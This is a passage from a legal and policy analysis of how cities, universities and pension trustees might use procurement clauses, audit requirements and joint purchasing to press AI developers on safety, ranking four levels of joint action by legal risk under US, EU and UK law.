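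Protected speech can still lead to expensive investigations. The FTC's inquiry into advertising boycotts reached Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, and Ad Fontes Media, which rates news outlets, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026). In August 2025 a judge blocked the FTC's demand for Media Matters' documents, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. The FTC was still fighting for the documents in an appeals court the following April. The Midas Project has a small staff and could hardly afford such a dispute.

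### The lowest responsible bidder

American cities and states usually have to hold a competition for contracts above a certain value. Many must then choose the "lowest responsible bidder", meaning the cheapest one that meets the tender's requirements and is honest and capable enough to do the work. For complicated purchases such as software, they can often weigh quality as well as price, so they could award points for safety.

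State courts disagree about how far a city can go beyond price and quality. In 2006 New York's highest court struck down a city law that required contractors to give unmarried partners the same benefits as spouses. It ruled this way partly because the state's bidding rules didn't allow the city to exclude capable bidders to promote a social policy. But in 1994 California's Supreme Court let Los Angeles require bidders to reach out to subcontractors owned by women and minorities. A city that wants an audit clause should check its own state's cases before copying another city's tender.

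A city should also put the condition in the tender from the start. If it adds an important requirement after the bids come in, a losing supplier can complain that it never had a chance to meet that requirement. In cooperative purchasing, the condition has to be in the tender before any city joins the contract.

### Customer or regulator?

A government can make choices as a customer that it couldn't impose on everyone by law. But if it uses its purchases to punish conduct elsewhere, a court may treat it as a regulator and ask whether its policy conflicts with federal law. Three Supreme Court cases illustrate the difference.

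Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. The Supreme Court struck the policy down in *Gould* (1986) because the state was adding its own penalty to those already in federal law, not trying to get better goods.

In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts agency in charge of cleaning up the harbor required every contractor to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes for ten years. The Court allowed this because the agency was acting like any owner who wants a particular job finished without interruptions.

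Massachusetts also penalized bidders that did business in Burma by treating their bids as if they were 10% higher. Congress then passed its own sanctions and gave the president control over them. In *Crosby* (2000), the Court struck down the Massachusetts law because it interfered with the president's flexibility, even though the state was spending its own money.

Now consider two conditions that a city might write into a tender. The first concerns the product:

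> Before changing the model that city staff use, the supplier will send the city the developer's test results for the new model.

The second concerns the developer's whole conduct:

> The city will not buy from a developer that uses any frontier model in-house without an external audit.

In *Cardinal Towing* (1999), a federal appeals court asked whether a condition served the government's own interest in buying efficiently, and whether it was narrow enough to show that the government wasn't trying to set general policy. The product condition does well on both questions because the city wants to know whether its new software is dangerous, and the rule applies only to models that it will use. The conduct condition looks much more like Wisconsin's blacklist.

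For now, the conduct condition might survive a federal challenge anyway, because Congress has passed no frontier safety law that conflicts with it. State bidding rules are the more immediate obstacle. The city's lawyers could improve the condition's chances by connecting the audit to the service. They might argue that the same staff and security systems protect the chatbot and the in-house models, and that a developer that loses control of one model could face a court order that interrupts the other. California's suit against OpenAI makes this argument more believable. A demand for a pause would be very hard to defend in the same way.

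Public buyers also have to respect suppliers' political rights. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that governments generally can't drop a contractor because of its political speech or loyalties. If a public university cancelled its contract over the political donations that started QuitGPT, OpenAI could argue that the university had violated the First Amendment. An audit clause would avoid this problem.

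### Could Washington override state purchasing rules?

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI laws, and the main federal proposals exempted state purchasing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to propose a single national standard. The proposal must not override state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI", according to the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

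That exception limits only the proposal to Congress, not the task force. Agencies may also consider attaching conditions about state AI laws to federal grants. A state that passes a demanding purchasing law could still be sued, though a single university's contract would be an unlikely target.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require audits and incident reports from large developers under a national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A buyer coalition would care about nearly the same subjects, but the bill exempts state procurement. This exception would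 help a state distinguish its purchasing rules from the Burma law, because Congress had not said whether its Burma sanctions left room for state laws.

Trahan's November 19 proposal would instead let states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones. Democrats are due to control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so this version may have a better chance. Either way, the wording of the exception will matter to cities and public universities, since "state procurement" might not clearly include them.

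A private university or employer has less to worry about, because its contract isn't a state law. In 1995, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state regulation of airlines didn't stop customers from suing an airline over its own promises to them. By the same reasoning, a buyer could probably still enforce a developer's promise to provide an audit summary. That promise would become more valuable if Congress replaced Illinois's audit rule with a weaker one.

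### Europe and Britain

EU law requires public buyers to link their conditions to the "subject matter" of the contract, meaning what they are buying. The EU's highest court applied this strictly in 2003 to an Austrian tender for electricity that gave 45% of the points for renewable power. The court accepted the 45%, but it objected that the tender rewarded bidders for renewable power beyond what the buyers would use and that the buyers had no way to check the bidders' claims.

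A Dutch university could give points for how a developer trained and tested the model it supplies, because current EU rules let buyers consider how a product is made, even if the process leaves no trace in the product. It would have trouble giving points for how the developer handles its other models. Under EU rules, buyers also shouldn't demand a general corporate responsibility policy. They should therefore ask how the developer's safety framework applies to the model supplied, not just whether the developer has one.

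European competition law may give public buyers more freedom than American law does. The EU's highest court held in 2006 that a public body isn't acting as a business when it buys goods for a non-commercial service. The case concerned Spanish hospitals, and a public school system might be able to rely on it. Universities that sell research or training have a weaker claim, but under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause problems if the group's combined market share is 15% or less.

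Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which applies to most public purchasing outside Scotland, also requires award criteria to relate to the subject matter. Scotland, where the University of Edinburgh is, has separate rules that closely follow the EU's. In England, a 1988 law generally forbids local councils to consider a contractor's involvement in defense or foreign policy, so a council could hardly reject OpenAI because of its Pentagon contract. Asking how OpenAI tests the model the council will use would be legally much safer.

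### What pension trustees may do

Trustees of private American pension plans must act solely in their members' interest, to pay benefits and reasonable costs. Public plans follow state law, which is usually similar. Trustees can ask companies about AI risk if they believe it could affect the value of the fund's investments. Writing to ask whether a company's AI contracts require notice of serious incidents fits easily within this duty. Trustees may also require such notice in the fund's own AI contract, since the fund has members' data to protect. They would find it much harder to justify paying twice as much for AI in order to reduce a danger to the whole world.

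Campaigners can correctly argue that a catastrophe would hurt everything a fund owns, but trustees would still have to explain how their decision reduced the danger enough to be worth the cost to members. Judges can be skeptical of broader aims. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had been disloyal to members of its retirement plan by letting BlackRock's environmental and social goals influence how it ran the plan. The judge later awarded no damages, but the ruling may still make trustees cautious.

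British trustees have a little more freedom. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees may consider non-financial concerns if they have good reason to think members share them and if there is no risk of significant financial harm.

Several Republican-led states have tightened the rules. A 2023 Florida law requires public pension funds to invest on financial grounds alone. It also forbids state agencies and local governments from considering a supplier's "social, political, or ideological interests" when they award contracts. An audit clause could still be allowed as a security requirement, but a clause about military work or political donations probably couldn't. A 2021 Texas law required many companies seeking large public contracts to certify that they didn't boycott energy companies, and a business group challenged it in court. Another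 state could write a similar law about boycotts of AI developers, which might keep banks that do business with the state out of a coalition.

### The four levels, from safest to riskiest

For American buyers with a small share of the market, the four levels of joint action rank as follows.

| Level | Legal risk | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing information | Low | Buyers share price plans or break a confidentiality clause | Share safety answers and leave out future bids |
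| 2. Common clause | Low to moderate | The FTC or a developer treats the shared standard as collusion | Let each buyer change or drop the clause |
| 3. Buying together | Moderate, lower for public cooperatives | The group grows too large, or the condition breaks bidding rules | Keep membership open and put the condition in the tender |
| 4. Pledge to refuse a supplier | Highest | The developer or the government sues over a group boycott | Get legal advice first, keep prices out and keep rival developers away |

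Levels two and three are close in legal risk. A public university that uses a long-established purchasing cooperative may face less risk than one that joins a new group to write a common clause, because state laws usually authorize cooperatives.

The threshold pledge proposed for the ten universities belongs at the bottom of the table, because it is written proof of an agreement to boycott. The universities would be safer copying SURF, which publishes its advice and lets each institution decide for itself. Several universities might then drop the same supplier without having promised one another anything. This would put less pressure on the developer in advance, but the universities would run a much lower risk of being sued by it.
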